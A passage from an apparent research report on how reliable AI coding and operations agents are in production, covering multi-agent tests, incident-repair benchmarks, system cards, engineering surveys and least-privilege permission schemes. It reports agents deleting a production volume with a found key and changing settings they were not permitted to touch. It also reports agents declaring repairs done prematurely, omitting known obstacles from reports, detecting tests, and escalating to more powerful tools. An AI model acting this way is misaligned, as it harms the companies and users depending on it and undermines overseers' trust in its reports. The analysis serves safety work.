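With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 points or less for the two weaker models. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company that has tested one agent alone therefore can't assume that a team of the same agents will behave as well, and a team's good result on one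 task may not carry over to another.

To find out why, the researchers had a model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and record whether any agent had run the finished program on the supplied artificial patient records, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. Mythos Preview's teams did each of these less often than its single agents. Each coder in a team was responsible for one part, and agents that noticed a problem elsewhere were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent, a pattern psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

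Companies usually want an agent to stay within its assigned task. The agent at PocketOS did great damage when it went outside its task and deleted a storage volume. But in a team of agents, the same restraint can leave a fault in the finished system that no agent treats as its responsibility.

Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. After the researchers adjusted for whether agents ran tests, discovered harm and attempted a fix, the difference shrank to 4 points. Testing and discovery accounted for about 7 points of the reduction and attempted fixes for another 13. The teams' failure to attempt fixes may have mattered more than their failure to check for harm, although the split depends on the order in which the researchers added the three behaviours. Runs with an attempted fix may also have differed in other ways. On the recommender task, these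 behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7.

In the most reliable remedy, the project manager wrote a document setting out safety requirements for the whole system and named one coder as safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any file. This raised the sepsis score by 32 points over the ordinary team. A safety lead without the document raised it by 26 points, though less evenly across models, and the document without a lead raised it by 15. The document did not lead to more testing, so Srinivasan and colleagues think it made the agents more cautious within their own parts of the program.

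Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the system as a whole. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close it either. A group chat helped with some models.

Suppose the booking service gives the database migration to one agent, the booking page to another and the reminder emails to a third. These results suggest assigning one of them to make test bookings from start to finish and letting it edit all three parts. That agent's mistakes could then affect all three parts, so it should do this work in staging, without production credentials.

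No agent deleted anyone's data in these tasks. The safer programs cost more to run because they treated more patients. The study provides evidence about neglected checks, which are one way agents can cause damage.

### Repairing simulated production systems

Tests of operations agents resemble the accidents at small companies more closely. Researchers run a copy of a real or realistic service, break something and give an agent the tools to repair it. On *SREGym* (2026), which introduces one fault at a time, leading agents correctly diagnosed up to 72.6% of faults and repaired up to 78.5%. Two tests from the autumn of 2026 are harder and check more closely for side effects.

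*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) has 20 tasks covering three applications, which are an online shop, a business-management system and a workplace chat service modelled on Slack. Simulated users kept sending traffic while the agent had an hour to find and repair the fault. To pass, the agent had to restore normal speed and error rates. The repair also had to survive a restart or a return of the fault's trigger, leave protected data intact and stay within the settings the task allowed. These additional checks ruled out shortcuts such as emptying a queue of waiting jobs to stop an alarm.

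The researchers ran 3,000 trials with ten models at various levels of reasoning effort. The best combination of model and effort level passed 64.3% of the time. Averaged over all effort levels, GPT-6 Astra passed 59%, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%, and the weakest models passed 26%.

In 448 of the 1,948 failures, the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit it to change. These 448 cases make up about 15% of all trials. Most of the changes affected a part of the system other than the one with the fault, and 51 altered protected settings on the database server. The brief instructions and hidden checks may not have made the limits clear to some agents. An unauthorised change may also be harmless, but an engineer who wasn't watching would have to find it before deciding whether to undo it.

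Many agents also stopped too soon. In 340 trials, an agent carried out every step of the correct repair but failed only because it declared the job finished before the service had recovered. Sometimes a backlog was still clearing, but more often the fault had left duplicate or inconsistent records. The booking service's agent could make the same mistake by fixing the code that allows double bookings but leaving the existing ones in the database.

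For the eight models with five reasoning-effort settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The average cost of a trial was 2.3 times as high at the highest setting as at the lowest.

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on overlapping faults, which can occur in real services. The researchers introduced about 60 faults over an hour into each of three demonstration applications, with an average of about six active at a time. Every two minutes, the harness started the agent with the full alert history and the agent's own notes. The agent had to work out which alerts belonged together, find the cause and repair it before the researchers removed the fault.

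The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, nearly all of it for grouping alerts and finding causes. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. A fixed set of rules with no language model came second, with 33.5. In one run, Claude Code identified the broken service but then tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the system rejected. It made the right repair, returning the service to its earlier version, with only two minutes left.

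The side effects varied widely. No agent attempted an operation on the forbidden list, such as deleting the whole test system. But one simple agent design took 22% of its actions outside the services affected by the fault when it ran the model Kimi K2.5, and 35% when it ran GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers also measured how much user traffic failed or slowed down, compared with a run with no intervention. Six of the 18 combinations of agent and model left users worse off than no intervention, two of them only slightly. The worst combination increased failed or slowed traffic by half. That combination had found the causes of 40% of the faults, more than almost any other, and took only 1.5% of its actions outside the affected services.

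Tian and colleagues intended the 60 faults in an hour as a stress test, and most companies will never see nearly that many. They also used inexpensive models, so stronger ones might do better. When a run had five faults instead of 60, one agent fully dealt with 16.7% of them, compared with none in the full test, but the shorter runs also differed in other ways.

Few of these tests include people. One exception, which Fu and colleagues cite, is DBA-Bench, a test of repairs to live databases. Human database administrators safely repaired the database in 93.4% of scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method. In R2Act, which they also cite, 39.5% to 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid repair. An operations agent could therefore be useful for reporting likely causes well before it is safe to let it make repairs.

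### Developers' tests for destructive actions

AI developers test their models before release and publish the results in system cards. Recent cards cover more kinds of misconduct than OpenAI's test of GPT-5.3-Codex on conflicting edits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on whether the model respects warnings and Auto-review's decisions, whether it deceives users about its coding work, and how it behaves in realistic work environments. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to cause data loss, obtain excessive access or take other improper actions in such environments.

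In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the company's products, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

Neither figure measures how often agents overreach in everyday work, where most tasks are possible and most agents run with some safeguards. The test also imitates a failure that OpenAI already knew about, so a score of zero is good evidence that an agent avoids that kind of overreach, but weaker evidence that it won't mistake production for staging during an easy task.

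OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. The two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. They were rated much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they act as intended, but more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. This is from the card's overview, as relayed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review on the thezvi blog. Such an omission can delay the discovery of damage, though it destroys nothing by itself. If an agent can't make a backup before a migration and doesn't mention this, the booking service may find out only when it needs the backup.

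GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. A model that detects a test may behave better there than at work, which would make the same score weaker evidence of good behaviour. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and concludes that similar scores mean developers are losing ground. The concern is reasonable, but signs of awareness don't show how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

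### Task success and the rate of damage

OpenAI has also estimated how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without human help. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) put the success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model, and 25% for writing code that serves finished models to users. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). These figures are estimates from one company's internal work, not results of a controlled experiment.

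TechRadar's summary of the figures, published with Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported the 25% success rate as a 75% failure rate, but that 75% also includes any task that an agent finished with some help from a person. Even a true failure may only waste time, for instance if the code doesn't run or a reviewer rejects it. The 21% of monitoring tasks that agents did not complete could include a late message about a slow computer or the shutdown of a healthy run after weeks of work, and each would lower the success rate by the same amount.

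Suppose the booking service tries two agents on 100 tasks each. The first completes 95 and asks for help with the other five. The second deletes the appointments table during one task but completes the other 99, so it has the higher success rate.

An agent can complete a task and still cause damage that nobody notices without checking. In *Incident-Arena*, agents carried out every step of the correct repair in 1,638 trials, but failed a safety check in 329 of them, or about one in five. A test for the repair steps alone would have counted all 329 as successes. Some agents fixed the fault and then kept making changes. In 38 trials, for example, an agent raised the number of database connections to a suitable level and later raised it above the permitted maximum.

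Ruling out rare harms also takes many trials. Fu and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra 300 times. If an agent caused no serious damage in 300 independent trials, its true rate of serious damage could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Repeated trials on the same 20 tasks reveal less than trials on 300 different tasks would. To show that the rate was below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 trials without serious damage, on tasks like those the agent will do at work. An agent that handled 50 tasks a day and did serious damage in 1% of them would cause an accident every two days on average.

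## What delivery data and surveys say about reliability

Testers need thousands of trials to measure a rare failure, but a busy software company makes thousands of changes in its normal work. Records of those changes and surveys of engineers may show whether organisations that use agents more also have more failures in production. Most of this evidence concerns faults in code, which a company can catch before release, and much less of it concerns agents that act directly on live systems.

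### Twice the changes, the same share of reverts

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company attributed about 90% of them to AI. The researchers estimate that AI itself caused somewhere between a 1.5-fold increase and the full doubling.

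The share of pull requests that were reverted (undone, usually because they caused trouble) declined slightly, which the researchers take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

If a company deploys more changes and the same share of them fail, it has more failures. Suppose the booking service deploys 50 changes a month, 4% of them fail, and each failure takes three hours to repair. The salons then have two failures and six hours of disruption a month. At 100 changes a month, they have four failures and twelve hours. To keep the disruption at six hours, the company would have to halve its failure rate or its repair time. At the company in the study, pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold and reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, according to the researchers' model, so engineers had more bad changes to undo even though a smaller share of changes was reverted.

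A revert rate also misses many failures. Engineers often fix a fault by writing another change, which the records show as a bug fix. A fault that nobody notices may never lead to a revert. Each revert counts once, whether the fault lasted two minutes or stopped the salons from taking bookings all weekend. He and colleagues also warn that the rate can look too low when the number of changes is growing. If engineers merge 100 changes in March and 200 in April, and in April they revert four of the March changes, April's revert rate is 2%, even though 4% of March's changes were bad.

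Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than new features or pull requests overall. Developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or the new code may have needed more repairs; the researchers lacked the data to tell which. They found that developers who had just merged AI-written code were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature, but the researchers could link the later change to the AI-written code only by author and repository.

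The clearest problem was in code review. The company's pull requests tripled while its pool of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests.

Code review has also declined elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with such signs. By June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use and to 46% for the rest, so reviewers may now be reading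 both kinds less closely.

### How much of the extra code reaches customers

A fault can't hurt customers until somebody releases it, and releases have grown much less than coding. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). If the failure rate per release stayed constant, 30% more releases would bring 30% more failures. The rate may rise, though, because each release would contain about twice as much work if both figures applied to the same team, so more could go wrong.

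O'Reilly reports that CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for software teams, recorded a similar pattern in 28 million runs. Activity rose 59%, but the median team's activity on its main branch fell 7%. The share of builds that succeeded was 70.8%, the lowest in five years. A failed build takes up a developer's time, but it may also mean that a test stopped a faulty change before any customer saw it.

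Some faults get past the tests. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that AI-assisted development more than doubled the number of changes Spotify merged each month. Singer's *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* describes an automated upgrade that passed the company's checks and then failed in production, affecting users. The upgrade may not have involved an AI agent, because Spotify was automating large-scale changes before it used agents for them. Spotify now schedules automated changes for the working hours of the team that owns the service, which should help people notice failures sooner.

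Singer, a senior vice president at Spotify, blames the pace of change more than poor AI code. That explanation fits the records from He and colleagues, though an executive has reasons to prefer it. Singer adds that small faults can accumulate across releases that each look healthy. Revert rates wouldn't capture those faults either, because no single change is bad enough to undo.

### What DORA measures

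Many companies track reliability with measures from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research team at Google. DORA defines the change fail rate as the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, such as a rollback or an urgent fix. Failed deployment recovery time is how long a team takes to recover from such a deployment. In 2024 DORA added the deployment rework rate, the share of deployments that are unplanned and made to fix bugs, which counts many of the repairs that a revert rate misses.

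DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for its 2025 annual report. Harvey and DeBellis (2025), in *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, give its main message as "AI doesn't fix a team; it amplifies what's already there". According to Sev's (2026) summary, *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*, greater AI adoption was associated with both higher throughput and more instability. Scientific American reports that 90% of respondents used AI at work, so the comparison is mostly between heavier and lighter users. The correlation also doesn't establish cause, because pressure to release quickly may lead teams both to use more AI and to break more things.

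DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that the 2025 report measured changes in standard deviations, which show how far a team moves relative to the others. Lightrun's *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026) cites DORA for a rise in instability of "almost 10%". If that figure began as a tenth of a standard deviation, it would mean that a team in the middle of the survey moved to about 54th out of 100, counting from the most stable, not that 10% more deployments failed.

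DORA published a further report in May 2026, on the financial return from AI. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) summarises its message as being that AI without good engineering "just scales your problems". *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game*, by the blogger 7ynk3r (2026), cites the report's figures of a 242% rise in incidents per pull request, a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents, and a modelled change failure rate that rises from 5% to 6% after adoption.

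The first two figures are hard to reconcile if they describe the same teams. If incidents per pull request rose 3.4-fold and total incidents only 1.6-fold, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, yet 7ynk3r also reports that teams completed more work. The figures may come from different samples or from different ways of averaging. *Ten takeaways from the AI Engineering Report 2026* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes another industry report's finding that the chance of an incident per merged change "has more than tripled". This is so close to 242% that the two reports may share the same data, so they may not confirm each other independently. Nielsen's source also links AI code to more bugs per developer, but that number would rise even if the code were no worse, because each developer now produces more of it.

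The modelled rise in the failure rate from 5% to 6% is the most modest of these claims, but it is still expensive when combined with higher output. A company that went from 100 deployments a month at 5% to 200 at 6% would have twelve failures a month instead of five.

### Where "four in five" came from

In October 2026 the trade site LeadDev reported that four in five organisations had suffered outages because of AI code. According to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026), the figure comes from a survey that the research firm Coleman Parkes conducted for Undo, which sells debugging tools. In July and August, Coleman Parkes surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies with complex, mission-critical software.

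The text of the LeadDev article *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) states the finding more exactly than its summary does. In the survey, 81% of respondents said their organisation had had an outage or another production incident "linked to its use of AI-coding tools" in the previous six months. An incident can be much milder than an outage, and "linked to" is weaker than "as a result of". AI tools can also contribute to a failure without writing any code, as in the Amazon incident that began with advice from an outdated wiki. The survey did not cover small companies with simple software, like the booking service.

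A large company will also nearly always answer yes to this question. Suppose every company released 1,000 AI-assisted changes in six months, and one change in 600 caused an incident. About 81% of the companies would have had at least one incident. If each had released 5,000 changes, almost all of them would have, even though the AI-written code was just as reliable. Without a matching figure for incidents linked to human-written code, the 81% doesn't show whether AI made software less reliable.

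Some of Undo's other numbers are unlikely to be measurements. For example, the leaders reported that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their teams fully understood it, but few companies could have a record of what their engineers understood.

Other companies with a commercial interest have published similar results. Qodo, which sells code-review tools, commissioned a survey of 500 people in the United States and concluded that both confidence in AI output and the rate of incidents were high. *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026) from New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems, has a heading that reads "78% more incidents", but according to the text below it, 78% of respondents reported more incidents. The text would be true even if each of those respondents had seen eleven incidents instead of ten, an increase of only 10%.

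Some survey answers match the delivery records. In the Undo survey, 79% of leaders said their release cycles were no faster than before AI, which fits the slow growth in releases. In the New Relic survey, 62% said their teams shipped AI code without checking it line by line, which fits the less thorough reviews. New Relic's respondents could also be right about incidents even if AI code is no more likely to fail, because companies are releasing more changes. The reported tripling of incidents per change is harder to reconcile with the revert records from He and colleagues. Either most incidents never lead to a revert, or the company they studied is unusual. It had generous AI budgets and many new repositories, and the researchers treat their productivity estimates as an upper bound.

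### Faults in code and direct actions

Most of these sources cover only changes that pass through a pull request or a deployment. They would not include the deletion at PocketOS, which the agent sent directly to Railway.

| Source | What it counts | Would it include the PocketOS deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Pull requests, reviews and reverts, from records | No |
| *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* | Human reviews and comments, from records | No |
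| CircleCI, via O'Reilly | Automated builds and tests, from records | No |
| DORA's change fail rate | Deployments that need immediate repair | No |
| Undo, via Stokel-Walker | Incidents that managers link to AI coding tools | Yes, mixed with faulty code |

A company could therefore report a falling change fail rate in the same month that an agent deleted its customer data. To track direct actions, the company would need to log each command an agent runs in production and link its incident reports to that log.

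Interviews offer a little evidence on how developers try to prevent such actions. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 15 professional developers, none above mid-level, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Some had begun to restrict their agents' permissions on their own initiative to manage security risks. Most rated their trust in AI between 4 and 7 out of 10, and one compared it to a slightly junior colleague whose work needs checking.

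One developer limited the agent with a configuration file of rules on code style and error handling. The rules made its work more predictable but could not have blocked a command. Another developer advised against giving an AI tool security keys or client details. That is a firmer limit, unless the agent finds the keys by itself, as the one at PocketOS did.

Bappy and colleagues then watched 14 of the developers use an AI tool on a coding task. According to the paper, none mentioned security in their first prompt, although a later passage implies that two did. Only two noticed a security problem that the task had not pointed out. Several had just described careful habits in the interview. The researchers had installed and configured the tool themselves, so the sessions provide little evidence of whether developers restrict permissions as consistently as they say.

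The paper concludes that current tools and organisations support none of these strategies. This is too strong for permissions, because Claude Code and Codex both have settings that restrict what an agent may do. But the developers described their precautions as personal habits, with no formal guidance. At a company without such guidance, an agent's access to the production database may depend on which developer started it.

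## Least-privilege permissions and how well they work

A company can set permissions for its agents instead of relying on each developer's habits. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) gave the classic statement of least privilege, which is that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Following this rule mainly reduces the average loss per error in the formula for expected harm.

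### Why companies settled for job roles

Few companies apply least privilege to each task. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, explains that someone would have to change an employee's access for every new task. Companies instead grant permissions by role, so each employee gets every permission the job might require.

Most of this access goes unused. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a 2023 analysis from Microsoft, which sells tools for managing access, in which accounts used only 1% of their cloud permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had more access than they needed.

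An agent may use permissions that its user has forgotten. But Noyan points out that agents also remove the old obstacle to narrower access, because their tasks arrive as text and a program can work out the permissions each one needs in milliseconds.

### The agent's identity

A company first has to choose whether the agent uses its own identity or the developer's. Using the developer's takes no setup, but the agent gets all of the developer's access, and the logs record its actions under the developer's name. Saltzer and Schroeder called the holder of permissions the "unit of accountability". A shared identity makes it hard to hold anyone to account, as happened at the financial technology startup whose agents worked through staff accounts.

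If the agent has its own identity, the booking service can give it less access than the developer has, and can cancel that access without locking the developer out. But if all five employees share one agent account, that account may gradually gain every permission that any of them has needed. A junior employee could then use the agent to do something that their own account forbids. Some newer systems avoid this by issuing a credential that identifies both the agent and the person it is working for, so a service can check what each may do.

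### What the credential covers

The next choice is which resources the credential gives access to. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of an agent connected to GitHub with an older type of access token. The agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can open. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. GitHub also offers tokens that give read-only access to a single repository.

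A credential can also be limited to one environment, such as staging, and to certain types of action. AWS sorts all actions into five types: list, read, tagging, write and permissions management. Permissions management is the most dangerous to grant, because an agent that can change permissions may be able to remove its other limits.

Limiting which tools an agent can use may not be enough. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends also limiting what the agent can pass to a tool, how much data the tool returns, and how much access a helper agent receives. For example, a restart tool could accept the name of the staging service but reject the name of the live one.

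Some operations have no single smallest permission. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined Google's catalogue of 517 programming interfaces, where any of several permissions may be enough for the same operation. Google leaves the choice to the developer, who may have to compare a permission that covers more data with one that allows more kinds of action.

Access can also last too long. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes an agent that must change a timeout in one file and then carry the change over to a second. The agent needs the second file only for that step, but an ordinary list of allowed files gives it access for the whole run. The paper's system, Portico, grants access to the file for that step and revokes it afterwards.

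### Short-lived credentials and sandboxes

A key saved on a laptop can last years longer than the task it was made for. The agent at PocketOS found such a key in an unrelated file. GitHub can instead give an app a token that expires after an hour and works only for named repositories. With Railway's connection for agents, the developer signs in through a browser and chooses which projects to share. The agent then receives short-lived tokens that are not stored on disk. The connection also limits the agent to a fixed set of tools, but an agent can still do damage with a tool it is allowed to use, so Abdelwahab is too confident in writing that this limit makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

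Key expiry mainly protects against later tasks that find an old key. It does little to prevent a mistake in the current task, because a key that lasts an hour leaves enough time for one like the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

A sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network. If the agent can read every file on a laptop, it may find a production key, and if it can also reach the whole internet, it can use that key. But a sandbox doesn't limit what the credentials inside it allow. Suppose the booking service's agent runs in a sandbox that lets it contact the cloud provider, and it holds the key to the whole account. If the agent requested a deletion, the provider would carry it out on its own servers, where the sandbox has no effect.

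### Railway's four kinds of access

Abdelwahab lists four ways to access Railway's API. The table shows what each would give access to if the booking service kept both its databases in one Railway project.

| Access | What it covers | What an agent at the booking service could damage |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything in a person's account, in every workspace they belong to | Both databases, and the developer's projects for other companies |
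| Workspace token | One workspace | Both databases, and any other project in the team's workspace |
| Project token | One project, or one environment within it | Both databases, or only the staging one |
| OAuth | The permissions a user grants to an outside app | Whatever the developer agreed to |

PocketOS's token for managing web addresses was an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab blames "the path of least resistance" in Railway's own design. The same thing can easily happen elsewhere. A token with too few permissions causes an error immediately, so developers in a hurry learn to choose a broad one, which works until something goes wrong.

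A project token might not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS either. Abdelwahab describes the three kinds of token by which part of Railway each gives access to, and mentions no limit on what someone with that access can do. PocketOS would have needed a token for production, because the web addresses that customers use belong to production, and that token might still have let the agent delete the volume. Of the four access methods, Abdelwahab describes only OAuth, which Railway designed for outside apps, as having detailed permissions.

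### Renaming a column in staging

Suppose the booking service wants to rename the `phone` column in its appointments table to `customer_phone`. It asks an agent to write the migration, update the code that uses the column, and test both in staging.

| Limit | What the agent needs | What it must not have | What could happen without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | An account of its own | The developer's login | The agent can do anything the developer can, and the log blames the developer |
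| Resource | The code repository and the appointments database | Backups, billing and the email service | It deletes a backup or emails all 200 salons |
| Environment | The staging database | The production database's password | It renames the live column, and the live code can no longer find it |
| Type of action | Reading the table and changing its structure | Creating accounts or changing permissions | It gives itself more access when a command fails |
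| Time | A credential that lasts an hour | A permanent key | Another agent finds the key months later |
| Files | The project folder | The rest of the laptop | It finds a production key in an old project |
| Network | The staging server and the site that supplies code libraries | The production server and the rest of the internet | It can use any key it finds |

The limit on the type of action is weaker than it looks. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, only a table's owner or an administrator can rename a column, and the owner can also delete the table. An agent with enough access to rename a column can therefore delete the whole staging table. The booking service can accept that risk in staging, where the appointments are made up and can be recreated, but not in production, so most of the protection here comes from the limit on environment.

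The company should test the limits before relying on them. A developer can log in with the agent's credential and try to open the production database. If the attempt succeeds, the agent's actual permissions don't match the intended ones in the table above.

A written list like this one can also help a model that checks the agent's actions. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports this benefit in tests of three coding agents on 372 cases each. Many were routine operations jobs, such as restarting services and cleaning up old branches.

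### Permissions computed for each task

Few companies would fill in seven rows for every request. Noyan tested whether software could fill them in from the task's description. The test set has 600 artificial requests to agents at a fictional company with six departments. Each request is labeled with the smallest set of permissions it requires, chosen from 15 permissions such as reading a database or sending email outside the company.

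Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model that a company can run on its own computers, on 500 of the requests and kept the other 100 for testing. The model estimates how likely a task is to need each permission, and the likelihood required to grant a permission is higher for risky permissions than for harmless ones. For comparison, Noyan also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, given instructions and six examples, and a simple method based on word frequencies.

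| Method | Tasks with at least one excess permission | Tasks missing at least one needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |
| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% |

Noyan also weighted the permissions by risk, from 1 to 3, for a total of 31 points across all 15. Limits by department removed 27.9% of those points on average. Adding RoBERTa's choices, at somewhat stricter settings, raised the reduction to 84.4%. Strict systems score too well on this measure because it also counts the removal of needed permissions, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. At the same settings, RoBERTa alone left the average task with about 4.9 points of access, of which only about 0.5 were excess, and this is better evidence that it works.

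Missing permissions are the bigger problem. Before the experiments, Noyan decided that a usable system must leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they need and reach an average precision of at least 0.90, meaning that about nine in ten granted permissions are needed. No setting met both conditions. The most successful repair, a fixed list of who could send external email, still left 18% of tasks without a permission they needed.

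No agent carried out these tasks, so the study doesn't measure how many an agent would have completed. If a company gave agents 50 such tasks a day, RoBERTa would leave about ten of them without a permission they need, and those tasks would fail or wait for a person. The company could have the model log the permissions it would deny without blocking them, but then the agents would keep access they don't need.

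Noyan's third layer was a set of rules against dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and contacting outside websites. The rules added nothing with RoBERTa in place. Without RoBERTa, they reduced three departments' access by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one half of a forbidden pair. A rule that blocked an agent only when it tried to use both halves should avoid most of these refusals, though Noyan has not tested one.

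A third of RoBERTa's risk-weighted excess came from the single permission to read databases, which covers both harmless and sensitive data. Splitting that permission in two would probably help more than using a more accurate model. The requests are artificial, and RoBERTa was trained and tested on the same six departments.

A task's description may not show which permissions the task needs. The salon's complaint about a double booking didn't mention a database migration, and nobody knew the fix needed one until the agent had read the code. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* asked models to write file permissions for 120 command-line tasks. The models often left out access that a later step required, while granting sensitive access that no step used. With more reasoning time, each model made its own type of error more consistently. Results improved when a model first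 simulated the task to list all the access it might need, then checked whether each entry was necessary.

### Elastic least privilege

If nobody can predict what access a task will need, an agent could start with little and get more temporarily as it works. Parkinson and colleagues call their design for this elastic least privilege. The agent's owner sets a small baseline of access that the agent always has and an outer boundary that it can't cross without a policy change. Between the two, the agent takes out leases, which expire automatically and draw on a budget that refills over time. The company also sets a ceiling, a list of actions and combinations that are forbidden however much budget the agent has left.

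The price per minute depends on everything the agent has borrowed:

Cost per minute = s × the sum of (h × w) over all borrowed permissions

Here w is the power of a permission. Parkinson and colleagues suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The value of h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, which in their example is access to untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something. It is 1.5 for an agent that has had one of the three and 3 for an agent that has had two, and the system refuses to grant the third.

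In the worked example, an agent must repair a failing build in a public repository. It has already read comments from strangers, which count as untrusted text, so the charge for reading the code is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public repository also lets the agent send information out, so the charge for reading and writing together is 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, or about 14 with the surcharge. The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, then borrows write access for six more and returns both permissions. The total charge is 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. It would have been 240 if the agent had borrowed both permissions for 20 minutes at the start.

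These numbers come from a short simulation with settings chosen for illustration. Parkinson and colleagues had no test set, and they did not measure excess access, missing access, or the effect on completed tasks. The budget in their proposal guarantees a limit on how much extra access an agent can hold and for how long, whatever the model does. But the guarantee holds only if every route to the company's systems goes through the program that issues the leases, and a single forgotten token in a file would let an agent bypass that program.

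The budget also limits an agent's access but not the damage it can do, since it can delete a database in the first seconds of a lease that uses little of the budget. Parkinson and colleagues therefore want the ceiling to exclude any access whose misuse cannot be undone, or else they want a person to approve each use of it.

### Whether agents choose the narrower tool

Visible prices can reduce the access agents use only if agents respond to them, and agents don't reliably choose the weaker tool. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete it. Six of the models each used a more powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones in more than 30% of tasks.

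Temporary errors made this worse. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only five tasks, but chose one in 13 tasks after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. The booking service's agent could do the same if the staging database refused a connection for a minute and the agent had access to an administrator's tool.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested one part of the elastic design on the same tasks. It labeled each tool with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. With the labels, the model Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool too early in 19.1% of tasks, down from 38.4%. But the share of tasks it completed without a powerful tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. It often tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors and then used a powerful tool, although every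 ordinary tool would have worked on the second attempt.

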